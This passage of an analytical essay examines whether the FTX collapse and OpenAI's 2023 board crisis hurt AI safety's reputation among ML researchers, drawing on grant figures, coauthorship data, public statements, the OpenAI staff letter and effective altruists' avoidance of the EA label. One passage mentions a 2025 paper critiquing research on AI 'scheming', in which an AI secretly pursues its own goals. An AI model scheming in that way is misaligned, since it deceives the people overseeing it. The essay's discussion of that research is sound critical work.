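Examples of continued cooperation are easier to find, partly because funders announce them. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency and major funder of American computer science, launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a university grant programme co-funded by Open Philanthropy. Talks about a joint programme probably began before FTX collapsed, but NSF officials could have backed out afterwards and did not. The programme is weaker evidence about the researchers it funded, because they were applying to the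 NSF and could list the grant as a government award even if they wanted nothing to do with EA.

New grants also followed the OpenAI crisis. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* records a two-year grant of $885,000 to the university in December 2024 for safety research and field-building led by Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox. Open Philanthropy's *Virtue AI NeurIPS Prizes* lists $30,000 for a competition on the safety of language models and agents at NeurIPS 2024, the same amount the Future Fund had promised for the ECCV prizes two years earlier. Organisers at a leading conference were evidently still willing to offer prizes funded by an EA-linked donor.

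Total funding has grown substantially. Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI", including universities and individual researchers, by Transformer's count. The Future Fund's AI grants had totaled about a tenth of that by June 2022.

A donor's spending mostly reflects the donor's own opinion. In the biomedical fields that suffered a retraction, funding fell because an outside agency gave less. AI safety's largest remaining donor, Coefficient Giving, already shared the field's concerns and had no reason to lose interest because of Bankman-Fried. If half of all ML professors had stopped applying, it could still have spent $205 million on non-profits and the other half. The yearly number of first-time applicants from ML departments would be a much better measure of researchers' opinion than total spending.

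### Workshops

Workshop attendance might be a more sensitive measure of goodwill than accepting a grant, because a workshop brings a professor less money and involves more time with the hosts. Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 to FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, for a two-day alignment workshop just before NeurIPS 2023. The conference opened on 10 December, less than three weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI. Many ML researchers were travelling to it anyway, which made the workshop easy to attend.

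FAR AI had also received support in August, before the crisis, so the grant is better evidence of its plans than of its guests' reaction. The number of senior academics who came would help only if it could be compared with an earlier workshop, and even then the organisers could fill empty seats by inviting more people. It would be more useful to know how many of the invited professors with no previous safety papers accepted, and whether any who had accepted before November then cancelled. No such figures are available for this workshop or for the robustness workshop that Open Philanthropy paid for after FTX collapsed.

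### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied joint papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and the main language processing conferences. They searched these for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that belonged to neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

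Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. They classed the 2,874 papers that scored 1 as pure safety and the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, while 609 fell in between. They scored authors in the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers, connecting coauthors.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. It may look odd that the overall figure is higher than both. The reason is that a collaboration between the fields counts against each of them separately but only once in the total. For every such collaboration there are 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics, so the overall share is

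(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83%

If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the share would have been about half rather than 83%, so the separation is real. But the calculation works only if everyone belongs to one of two camps, and 51% of the authors in the network had mixed scores. Roytburg and Miller must have either assigned these people to a camp or left them out. If they left them out, the 83% describes only specialists and exaggerates the divide.

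A larger problem is that the 83% reflects the gap between safety and ethics, not between safety and ML at large. The study labels authors by their papers in the sample. An ML professor who had never worked on safety, and then wrote two papers with an EA-funded group, would count as a safety researcher working with other safety researchers. Cooperation between mainstream ML and safety researchers would therefore raise the 83%, and a boycott by mainstream ML researchers could lower it. Many "safety" authors also have no connection with EA, since the field's vocabulary includes ordinary ML topics such as robustness.

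Roytburg and Miller give no collaboration figures by year, only the number of papers in both fields combined:

| Year | Papers | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 | |
| 2021 | 667 | +31% |
| 2022 | 938 | +41% |
| 2023 | 1,181 | +26% |
| 2024 | 1,871 | +58% |
| 2025 | 1,275 | incomplete, without NeurIPS and ICML |

Growth was slowest in the year after FTX collapsed, but that is weak evidence of harm. Nearly half of the papers are about ethics, some of the conferences do not meet every year, and researchers had started work on many of the 2023 papers before the bankruptcy. In 2024, when a loss of goodwill should have been easier to see, growth more than doubled, though the boom in language models alone could have caused that.

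Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, so others could improve on their analysis. A useful measure would be the share of each year's safety papers with at least one author who had previously published at NeurIPS or ICML but never on safety. Calculating it would require the full set of 102,329 papers, because the filter removed these authors' other papers. A fall in this share from about 2024, especially among groups that never had FTX money, would suggest that ML researchers had begun to distance themselves from AI safety.

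### Publishing outside ML conferences

Many AI safety researchers never tried to publish with ML researchers, so a weak connection between the two fields would not prove that ML researchers had pulled away. Safety researchers outside academia gave David Krueger reasons that had nothing to do with scandal, such as being too busy, although he reported them in 2023, after FTX collapsed.

Urgency is a large part of why some AI safety researchers skip conferences. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. ML researchers also depend less on conferences than they used to. FAR AI's founder, Adam Gleave, said that people have usually seen the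 big papers on Twitter before a conference begins. Overworked reviewers also increasingly use ChatGPT to write their reviews, which makes the wait harder to justify.

Safety researchers' own institutions can also keep outsiders away. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher needs "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. An ML professor who wanted to join might have to start by posting on LessWrong, a site that some of Krueger's academic colleagues laughed at.

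These habits predate both the FTX collapse and the OpenAI crisis, so they better explain why collaboration was already weak. Collaboration may still have declined further afterwards. The habits are also partly related to reputation. Some safety researchers may have stopped submitting papers because academics had treated them as cranks, which also began before the scandals. These researchers may have said they were too busy because that was easier than saying reviewers looked down on them.

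Commercial secrecy also makes joint research a less reliable measure of AI safety's standing. From around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their researchers could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Any reaction to the FTX collapse or the board crisis would have appeared in 2023 or 2024, but a university researcher who lost a co-author at OpenAI in those years may have lost them because of this review process instead.

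## What researchers said about safety advocates after each event

Hardly any ML researchers have said publicly that FTX or OpenAI's board changed their opinion of safety advocates. The best-known critics repeated objections they had held for years. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most famous researchers who did change their minds, became more worried about AI in the months after the FTX collapse, and both said the reason was AI's progress.

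| Speaker | Earlier position | Later statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, AI ethics researcher | Warned in a 2021 paper about the race to build ever larger language models | Blamed EA's money for that race, November 2022 | None on AI |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | Argued in 2019 that AI would have no urge to take over | Called the fear ridiculous, June 2023 | None |
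| Andrew Ng, Stanford computer scientist | Compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, 2015 | Accused big companies of spreading fear of extinction to hold back open-source rivals, October 2023 | None on the danger |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | Thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away | Left Google to speak freely about the danger, May 2023 | Much more worried |
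| Yoshua Bengio, pioneer of neural networks | Expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries | Thought it might take 5 to 20 years, summer 2023 | Much more worried |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | Voted to dismiss Altman | Regretted it three days later | On the dismissal, not on AI risk |
| Jaan Tallinn, donor and investor | Put millions into EA-linked non-profits and AI start-ups | Called EA-motivated governance of companies fragile, November 2023 | On company governance, not on AI risk |

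### Gebru's essay on EA money

Nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Timnit Gebru attacked effective altruism's influence on her field in WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). Gebru had co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused a demand to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

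Her argument starts from EA's belief that preventing an AI apocalypse is the world's most pressing problem. Billionaires who share this belief, or who have moved in EA circles, fund institutes, companies, think tanks and university groups. In her account, some of them founded OpenAI to build "beneficial" AI, and its language model GPT-3 started a race to build ever larger models. These models produce hateful text and disinformation, which mostly hurt people who are already marginalised. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote, so a field that claims to make AI safe has ended up spreading harmful products.

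Gebru's example from machine learning was a safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022. Its organisers advertised the FTX Future Fund as a sponsor and offered $100,000 in best paper awards, an amount she had not seen in any academic discipline.

There is good evidence that EA donors influence what safety researchers study. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety took money from both FTX and Open Philanthropy, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks has a stake in the dispute because he favours other kinds of safety research, but he has no reason to disparage AI safety as a whole. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who studies the AI safety community, said in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation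 of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. Such a grant pays for more safety research, though the professor may have wanted to do it anyway.

Gebru's claim that EA's money caused the race is weaker. Two of the harmful products in her essay are Galactica, a science model that Meta took offline after three days, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. She does not trace either to EA donors. Meta's chief AI scientist was LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI takeover are absurd. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "paternalistic". Gebru writes that OpenAI then dropped a restriction on sharing realistic faces. That looks like ordinary commercial competition, in which the company least interested in safety set the standard.

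Her account of OpenAI's origins also depends on a loose definition of EA. She counts Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as part of EA because they spoke at EA conferences, Musk in 2015 and Thiel in 2013, and because Musk called longtermism a close match for his philosophy. Open Philanthropy, which is clearly part of EA, gave OpenAI only about 3% as much as Microsoft first invested. Anthropic fits her argument much better, since it builds large language models and, she wrote, got most of its $704 million from EA billionaires, including Bankman-Fried.

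Gebru wrote very little in the essay about what the fraud reveals of EA's character. She mentioned the scandal to say that EA's influence on AI had received less attention. Her argument would have been just as strong if Bankman-Fried had been honest, and there would have been more of the funding she objected to.

A year later, Semafor reporter Louise Matsakis connected the two events, writing that in both cases people in EA had cut themselves off from practical expertise. Bankman-Fried, she wrote, had surrounded himself with fellow effective altruists and ignored established norms about risky investments, and OpenAI's board had apparently dismissed Altman without consulting lawyers or communications professionals. The comparison is a fair criticism of the people involved but weak evidence about a whole movement, because she picked the two cases after they had gone wrong, and many founders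 and boards with no interest in philosophy have been just as careless.

Someone copied the WIRED essay to the EA Forum and proposed a database of misinformation about EA in major news outlets. One user replied that careful people would see through "bad-faith hit-pieces", and that keeping such a list would make EA look like Scientology. Another thought Gebru had made a good case about the harms of existing AI, but was wrong that investors' interests had captured safety research. This user suggested that the best way to refute her would be to work on the harms she described. None of them wrote as a safety researcher, so the exchange is only a sample of opinion within EA.

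### What critics thought before the collapse

Gebru disliked AI safety before FTX collapsed. Her paper on large language models, written with Margaret Mitchell and others, already contained the warning about a race, and she lost her job over it two years before the fraud came out. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes a tweet of hers about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit", though the post's author thought that people like Gebru should be EA's natural allies. In a later Truthdig discussion, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said she was primarily interested in the eugenics angle of the AGI movement. That objection concerns the history of an idea and does not depend on the theft of FTX customers' deposits.

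Critics closer to EA had also formed their views before FTX collapsed. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had worked alongside effective altruists, published *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) two months after the bankruptcy. She recalled that by 2021 she and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought much of the methodology of existential risk research "made no sense". She wrote that EA funded and populated the field, and that disagreeing with the field's core assumptions had become exhausting.

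The FTX collapse mainly gave both women an audience. A magazine editor had an obvious reason to want an article about effective altruism in November 2022, and would have been harder to persuade in October.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe a similar pattern in the wider quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. They write that the tension was several years old and that press coverage, open letters and social media posts made it more prominent. Some of that coverage was about FTX, but by 2023 much more was about ChatGPT and its successors.

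### The letter from OpenAI's staff

The largest collective statement after either event was a letter from OpenAI employees. On 20 November 2023, they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter. Nobody seems to have published a count of the safety researchers among them, but they included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and led the company's largest alignment team with Jan Leike. Leike publicly called for the board to resign.

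The signers accused the directors of lacking competence and judgement, and of never giving written evidence for their allegations against Altman. They also complained that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), a hostile opinion piece, gives this as one reason Sutskever joined the call for the board to resign.

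That last complaint is the best evidence that staff had turned against safety advocates. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone may well believe that destroying OpenAI would sometimes be better than letting it continue, but to most employees this must have sounded fanatical. Staff who wanted to keep building quickly also had reason to fear Emmett Shear, whom the board had just put in charge. According to The Daily Beast, he had said two months earlier that he would cut the pace of AI development from a ten to a two.

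The signers were angry at the four board members who had dismissed a popular chief executive on a Friday and still had not explained why by Monday. They did not mention effective altruism or describe themselves as opponents of safety. Near the start of the letter they wrote, "Our work on AI safety and governance shapes global norms."

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. Before the crisis, the company was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and those shares might be worth very little if it fell apart. Microsoft was offering everyone a job, so signing carried little risk. An employee who refused would be siding with a board that seemed to have lost, and nearly all their colleagues would see it.

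With so many reasons to sign, a signature is very weak evidence of any one of them. Suppose that 30% of OpenAI's employees distrusted safety advocates, and that every one of these people signed. Since about 91% of all employees signed (700/770), the share of distrustful people among the signers would be

0.30 / 0.91 ≈ 33%

Because nearly everyone signed, knowing that someone signed can raise the probability that they distrusted safety advocates by at most about a tenth of its starting value, for example from 30% to 33%. The few dozen who did not sign would be more interesting to interview.

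Sutskever's expression of regret was similarly narrow. In the same post, he wrote "I never intended to harm OpenAI" and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company, but he did not retract his concerns about Altman's honesty or about AI.

Sutskever and Leike's later actions make it very unlikely that they had changed their minds about safety. Both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and joined Anthropic, while Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Two of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers had wanted the directors gone and remained as worried about AI as before. They were unusually committed, however, and an ordinary engineer who signed the letter may well have concluded that people who worry about AI risk should not run companies.

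### Who blamed effective altruism

Most of the people who publicly blamed EA that week were not ML researchers. Vinod Khosla was an investor in OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Armstrong wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "just torched $80B of value" ("decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down). Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Armstrong and predicted that the affair would make EA even less popular. Roberts edited Fortune's cryptocurrency coverage and had spent the previous year on Bankman-Fried's downfall, so he was quick to connect the two events.

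Such news articles probably influenced some ML researchers, but they record what investors, executives and journalists thought, and those groups' interests differed from researchers'. An investor loses money if a board stops a company's work, whereas a university researcher who competes with OpenAI for students and attention may gain from it.

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, both famous academics, reject the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but they were arguing against it years before either event. In 2015, Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals.

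LeCun's and Ng's later statements were harsher but made much the same point. LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that the fear of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2023, about three weeks before the OpenAI crisis, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software. Ng was already sceptical about the danger before he made this accusation, and he directed it at companies, not effective altruists.

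During the crisis, rumours spread that OpenAI had made a dangerous breakthrough called Q* and that this had alarmed the board. LeCun told his followers to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q*. He was rejecting a technical claim, as he had many times before, and his opinion of safety advocates was already so low that the board could do little to lower it. He also worked for a company that gave its models away and stood to lose from strict rules, which is another reason not to treat him as a typical academic.

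Jaan Tallinn's criticism is more surprising because he agreed with the people he was criticising. He called "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" fragile and told Semafor that the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended". The word "voluntary" matters because OpenAI's promise to put humanity before profit failed the first time the board tried to act on it. Someone who concludes that voluntary commitments are unreliable will probably want binding rules from governments, which is roughly what many safety advocates already wanted. Tallinn still judged the outcome by its effect on AI risk, and cited a prediction market whose users thought the crisis had made things worse.

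Tallinn, a donor who trained as a physicist and made his money as a programmer, is not an ML researcher. His remark is useful mainly because it went against his own interest. If a major EA donor thought the movement's approach to running AI companies had failed, researchers with no stake in the movement are unlikely to have thought better of it.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with LeCun. Both began warning about advanced AI in the spring of 2023, less than six months after the FTX bankruptcy. At that time, anyone who looked up who funded AI safety would have found Bankman-Fried's name.

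Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had been impressed by how much knowledge large language models contained. He had also come to believe that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, because thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them at once, while people have to teach each other slowly. Bengio said that ChatGPT had made him shorten his estimates, and that he had begun to think about what this meant for his children and grandson.

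Neither Hinton nor Bengio gave FTX, effective altruism or its donors as a reason for or against his new view. They had judged the danger by what the models could do. This is good evidence that the scandal did not stop very prominent researchers from agreeing with safety advocates in public. But Hinton and Bengio were unusually well protected, since nobody could plausibly accuse either of joining a cause for a grant or a job. A junior lecturer who said the same things in 2023 might have had to answer more questions about effective altruism.

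Ahmed saw the same shift among less famous people. She said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that when ChatGPT came out, many people who had been sceptical and on the fringes of the safety community "suddenly" became very concerned about AI's risk. She criticises that community and regards much of its work as speculative, so she had no motive to exaggerate its appeal.

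Hinton also commented on the OpenAI crisis at a press conference in October 2024, on the day he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. He said he was particularly proud that "one of my students fired Sam Altman", referring to Sutskever. He explained that OpenAI had begun with a strong emphasis on safety and that Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profits. Hinton therefore accepted the story that the dismissal was about safety, and he thought better of those responsible for it. The coup story could improve safety advocates' reputation with researchers who shared their fears and damage it with those who did not.

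### Accounts from 2024 and 2025

In late 2025, Transformer quoted Naomi Saphra comparing AI safety with religious recruiting. Her comparison probably doesn't reflect either event, though it came long after both. She was explaining why academics had been suspicious of the field until recently, and she described them as wary of being converted, not of fraud or bad governance. If FTX had been important to the academics she knew, their suspicion should have grown after 2022, but by her account safety has since become a popular subject in universities.

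Transformer reports that some circles still have "considerable distrust" of safety research, and its examples concern research methods. In a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, a group of researchers compared the field to the ape language experiments of the 1970s, whose scientists over-interpreted what they saw because they badly wanted to believe chimpanzees could talk. The group warned that a small set of authors from a "tight-knit community" had written most of the papers on scheming and were at risk of groupthink. This criticism would apply even if the community had no connection to FTX.

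The most detailed outside study of the AI safety community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. It appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday, a journal about the internet. The team began the work at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. They analysed four activities that they believe hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In a separate study, they asked people working on alignment what they did.

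Ahmed told Hendrix that she had met people with these ideas for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, and had found them tightly knit but not mainstream. Bankman-Fried started giving money away in 2022, and the project began because she wanted to see what so much capital would do for them. She asked her co-authors why the study would be worth having if the community dissolved within a year. By May 2024 she thought "the opposite" had happened, and the published paper describes the community as "still going strong" after FTX's bankruptcy.

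Her answer is better evidence than most, because she had thought beforehand about what a collapse would mean and then observed that none happened. However, the study is about how the community sustains itself, not what other ML researchers think of it. A group can grow by recruiting students while professors lose respect for it. The research was also largely done before the OpenAI crisis, since Semafor was already linking to what appears to be an early version in November 2023.

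Ahmed told Hendrix that the professors who took Future Fund money thought of it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere" and did not ask what ideology was behind it. If they never connected the money with a movement, the donor's crime gave them little reason to think differently about AI safety. They might have been more annoyed about the missing money than about the fraud. Ahmed also used to meet people at AI events who wore EA-branded clothing and told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community, and she was still hearing this in 2024.

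*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field, drawing on Ahmed's finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. This reliance makes a scandal more dangerous, because outsiders who cannot check a claim have to decide whether to believe the person making it. The code would require public evidence and documentation, so that a sceptical ML professor could judge a result without trusting its author.

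### Researchers who kept quiet

The seven or eight famous people quoted are a poor sample of machine learning researchers. Even a dozen would be less than 0.1% of the nearly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey. The people quoted are also the most likely to have had firm opinions before the events, because journalists call people already known for being quotable. A scandal could most influence researchers who had no view of effective altruism in 2022 and whose first impression of it came from Bankman-Fried's arrest, but hardly anyone asked them.

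Some changes of mind are also more likely to become public than others. Newspapers give prominent coverage to a famous scientist who starts to fear his own invention. A professor who decides that safety advocates are amateurs has no reason to announce it, and may not want to offend colleagues or a possible funder. Public statements therefore probably overstate the movement towards concern about AI and understate any loss of respect for safety advocates.

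Academic publishing may also hide some criticism. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that several of its papers had been hard to publish. Reviewers had objected that the papers were too negative about "the community" or generalised too much about people. Metcalf thought that even interdisciplinary computing venues pressured authors not to criticise their own field. The two editors were defending papers they had chosen to publish, and some of the reviewers may have been right. But if such pressure exists, ML conference papers may show less hostility to AI safety than researchers feel.

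Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and wrote about AI safety before becoming a fierce critic of the movement, told Hendrix about contacts at DeepMind who privately disliked the ideology behind AGI but kept working on narrow technical problems. People like them could have lost all respect for effective altruists after FTX or the OpenAI crisis without changing their work or saying so publicly.

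## Labels, open letters and appointments

Since FTX collapsed, well-known people in AI safety have become reluctant to call themselves effective altruists, and 38% of EA members surveyed in December 2022 were less likely to associate with the movement publicly. Over the following years, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to slow their industry down. The EA label has fared much worse than the cause of AI safety, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

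### Anthropic's answers about EA

In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED: "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." She thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

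People who knew Anthropic's history found these answers bizarre. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, the former Open Philanthropy executive, who had joined Anthropic that January. Their 2017 wedding website described them both as "excited about effective altruism". Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he shared a house with Karnofsky while advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Askell was the 67th to sign and used to be married to William MacAskill.

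The Amodeis may never have called themselves effective altruists, so they are not a clear case of label avoidance. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that neither has identified as one. Daniela Amodei once compared herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology but has no "political affiliation", a description that probably fits many people who like EA's ideas. AFP reports that Dario is considered a key figure in EA's early days but now distances himself from it. Askell displays her pledge on her personal website, which suggests she is not trying to hide her past.

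FTX gives Anthropic's executives an obvious motive to keep their distance from EA, since Bankman-Fried led the company's funding round in April 2022. They would have reason to do so even if FTX had been an honest business, because much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people in EA, some of whom think nobody should be building such powerful systems yet. Not all the staff seem to share this reluctance. One employee said in an online discussion of the interview that they identified as an effective altruist, that many colleagues did too, and that Anthropic was "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company.

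Hostile writers still link Anthropic with EA, which the executives may have hoped to prevent. *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, a polemic published by Spiked in February 2026, calls the connections "so deep it's tempting to think of the company as an EA vehicle".

### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by its communications director, explains that the organisation had begun to work with many donors, while outsiders still thought of it as the staff of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI. The word "Open" had referred partly to unusual transparency, which the organisation had given up as it grew. It had once published notes from nearly every conversation with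 an expert.

The communications director did not mention EA or FTX. Neither did the chief executive, Alexander Berger, in the announcement that Coefficient Giving (2025) published the same day. Berger claimed credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, so the organisation was not trying to hide its connection with AI safety.

The name "Open Philanthropy" did not contain "effective altruism", so dropping it did not remove an EA label. The organisation had already kept some distance from the movement. In March 2025, Gooen observed in a running thread, *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* (2020), that Open Philanthropy paid for most EA activity but did not claim to be highly EA itself.

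A wish to avoid EA's reputation may still have played a part. Berger wanted to attract more rich donors. The organisation directed over $100 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. If such donors dislike EA, it makes sense to leave the movement out of an announcement aimed at them. Moskovitz once wrote, apparently about EA, that if the brand "wasn't so toxic" there might be more than one foundation like his to negotiate with. This is a decent reason to suspect that motive, but the stated reasons are plausible and would have been enough on their own.

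An ML professor who read hostile articles about Open Philanthropy in 2023 might not recognise it under its new name, Coefficient Giving, in 2026. If more professors apply for its grants from now on, the reason could be that they have forgiven EA or just that they don't know whose money it is.

### Whether to disown EA

Some people in AI safety think the EA label hurts the field's standing with ML researchers. In an online discussion about how to organise the field, one of them argued that safety techniques help only if the engineers who build AI systems use them, so alignment papers should appear at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. He guessed that this would be easier if fewer researchers saw AI safety as "that weird idea coming from EA/rationalist folks". He did not want a complete break from EA, and had no objection to EA donors continuing to fund the research.

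Matt Reardon, who tries to revive local EA groups, argued against distancing oneself from EA in *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, an essay prompted partly by the Anthropic interview. He wrote that people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 began calling themselves "EA adjacent". He did not object to their dropping the label and never bringing it up, only to their giving evasive answers when asked. He argued that anyone who asks an AI executive about EA probably already knows about the executive's past, and anyone else can look it up. An evasive answer therefore hides nothing and makes an innocent connection look shameful.

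Reardon suggested that Amodei and Askell could have said, for example, that they had been involved with EA for years and had a lot of sympathy for its core ideas, but saw Anthropic's work as quite distinct. He also pointed out that people who distance themselves from EA harm those who stay, because if the respectable members all leave, the rest suffer more from guilt by association.

The two sides disagree about how many people would hold EA against a researcher. Reardon thinks the outside world barely knows the movement exists. In a related discussion, someone objected that EA has a bad reputation in technology, because of Bankman-Fried and because many people wrongly believe OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman for EA reasons. The reply was a guess that perhaps 20% of people in technology recognise the name.

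Suppose that guess is right, and that a quarter of those who recognise EA dislike it, which is about the share Rethink Priorities found among Americans who knew of it. Using the label would then put off

0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

of a technical audience. These 5% know what EA is, so they are also the people most likely to notice a false denial. Saying nothing would avoid most of the cost without that risk.

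The numbers may be much worse among ML researchers, who are more likely than most people in technology to have heard of EA. Nobody has measured how many of them recognise the label or how many of those dislike it, so both sides are relying on their impressions of colleagues. If 60% recognised it and half of those disliked it, the label would put off 30% of ML researchers, and a young researcher who needs co-authors would have good reason to leave it out of a biography.

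Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has deliberately kept the label, writing "I still identify as an effective altruist, not EA adjacent". In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* he called FTX a good reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons, but said it had no bearing on whether he accepted EA's philosophy. His research is well known, so the label is unlikely to do him much harm, and his example is weaker evidence about what a doctoral student could safely say.

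Distancing AI safety from EA may have drawbacks even if it works. Reardon describes EA groups that have taken neutral names or turned into "AI safety" or "AI security" groups, and he worries that they will forget why they first cared about AI. He had met several impressive people who had finished an introductory AI safety course and seemed unaware that anyone feared human extinction. Playing down extinction, the field's strangest claim, may well make it more attractive to ML researchers, but some of them will then be joining a different cause from the one its founders had in mind.

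80,000 Hours now concentrates on AI, and the head of its web programme argued in a memo that it should keep teaching EA's ideas and encouraging people to join the movement. She reasoned that nobody knows which AI projects will help, so the work needs people who keep reconsidering what they are doing, and that an openly moral community helps them resist money and political fashion. One of the colleagues who commented on the memo thought that newcomers no longer needed EA to see that AI mattered, whereas earlier recruits had to be "weird enough" to see it before AI was everywhere.

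### Other reasons to avoid the label

Not everyone who avoids the label does so because of FTX. Readers of Reardon's essays offered several other explanations, some of them from their own experience:

| Reason for avoiding the label | Would it exist without FTX? |
|---|---|
| Fear of being associated with Bankman-Fried | No |
| Feeling let down by EA's leaders | Partly: some people think the leaders ignored warnings about him, but one had left earlier over their response to complaints about racism |
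| Outsiders imagine a single kind of effective altruist | Yes |
| Disagreement with utilitarianism or longtermism | Yes |
| Disagreement with other effective altruists over whether to build AGI | Yes |
| Wanting to seem a neutral judge of the evidence | Yes |
| An old habit of treating EA as a question, not an identity | Yes: one British member says many people avoided the label before 2020 |

An AI safety researcher whose work EA donors had funded gave the clearest account of a philosophical change of mind. The researcher had once identified as an effective altruist but now preferred "EA-adjacent", and said FTX and public relations had nothing to do with the change. The researcher attributed it to rejecting moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts), utilitarianism, longtermism and the idea that everyone's interests should count equally. Someone hiding a fear of scandal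 could give the same reasons, but would be unlikely to thank EA's donors in the same comment, as this researcher did.

People may not know why they avoid the label. One reader of *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* admitted that they might tell themselves they avoided it to make AI safety more persuasive, when they were really worried about status or future jobs. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the distancing is due to FTX, but the collapse clearly accounts for some of it, since the 38% were answering a question about its effects. People rarely mention OpenAI's board when they explain why they distanced themselves.

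Criticism from EA's own members can also put people off. In the discussion of the Anthropic interview, some people thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website. One of them, who recruits for EA organisations, said several candidates had declined leadership jobs because they didn't want strangers criticising their personal lives on EA's forum.

### The extinction statement of 2023

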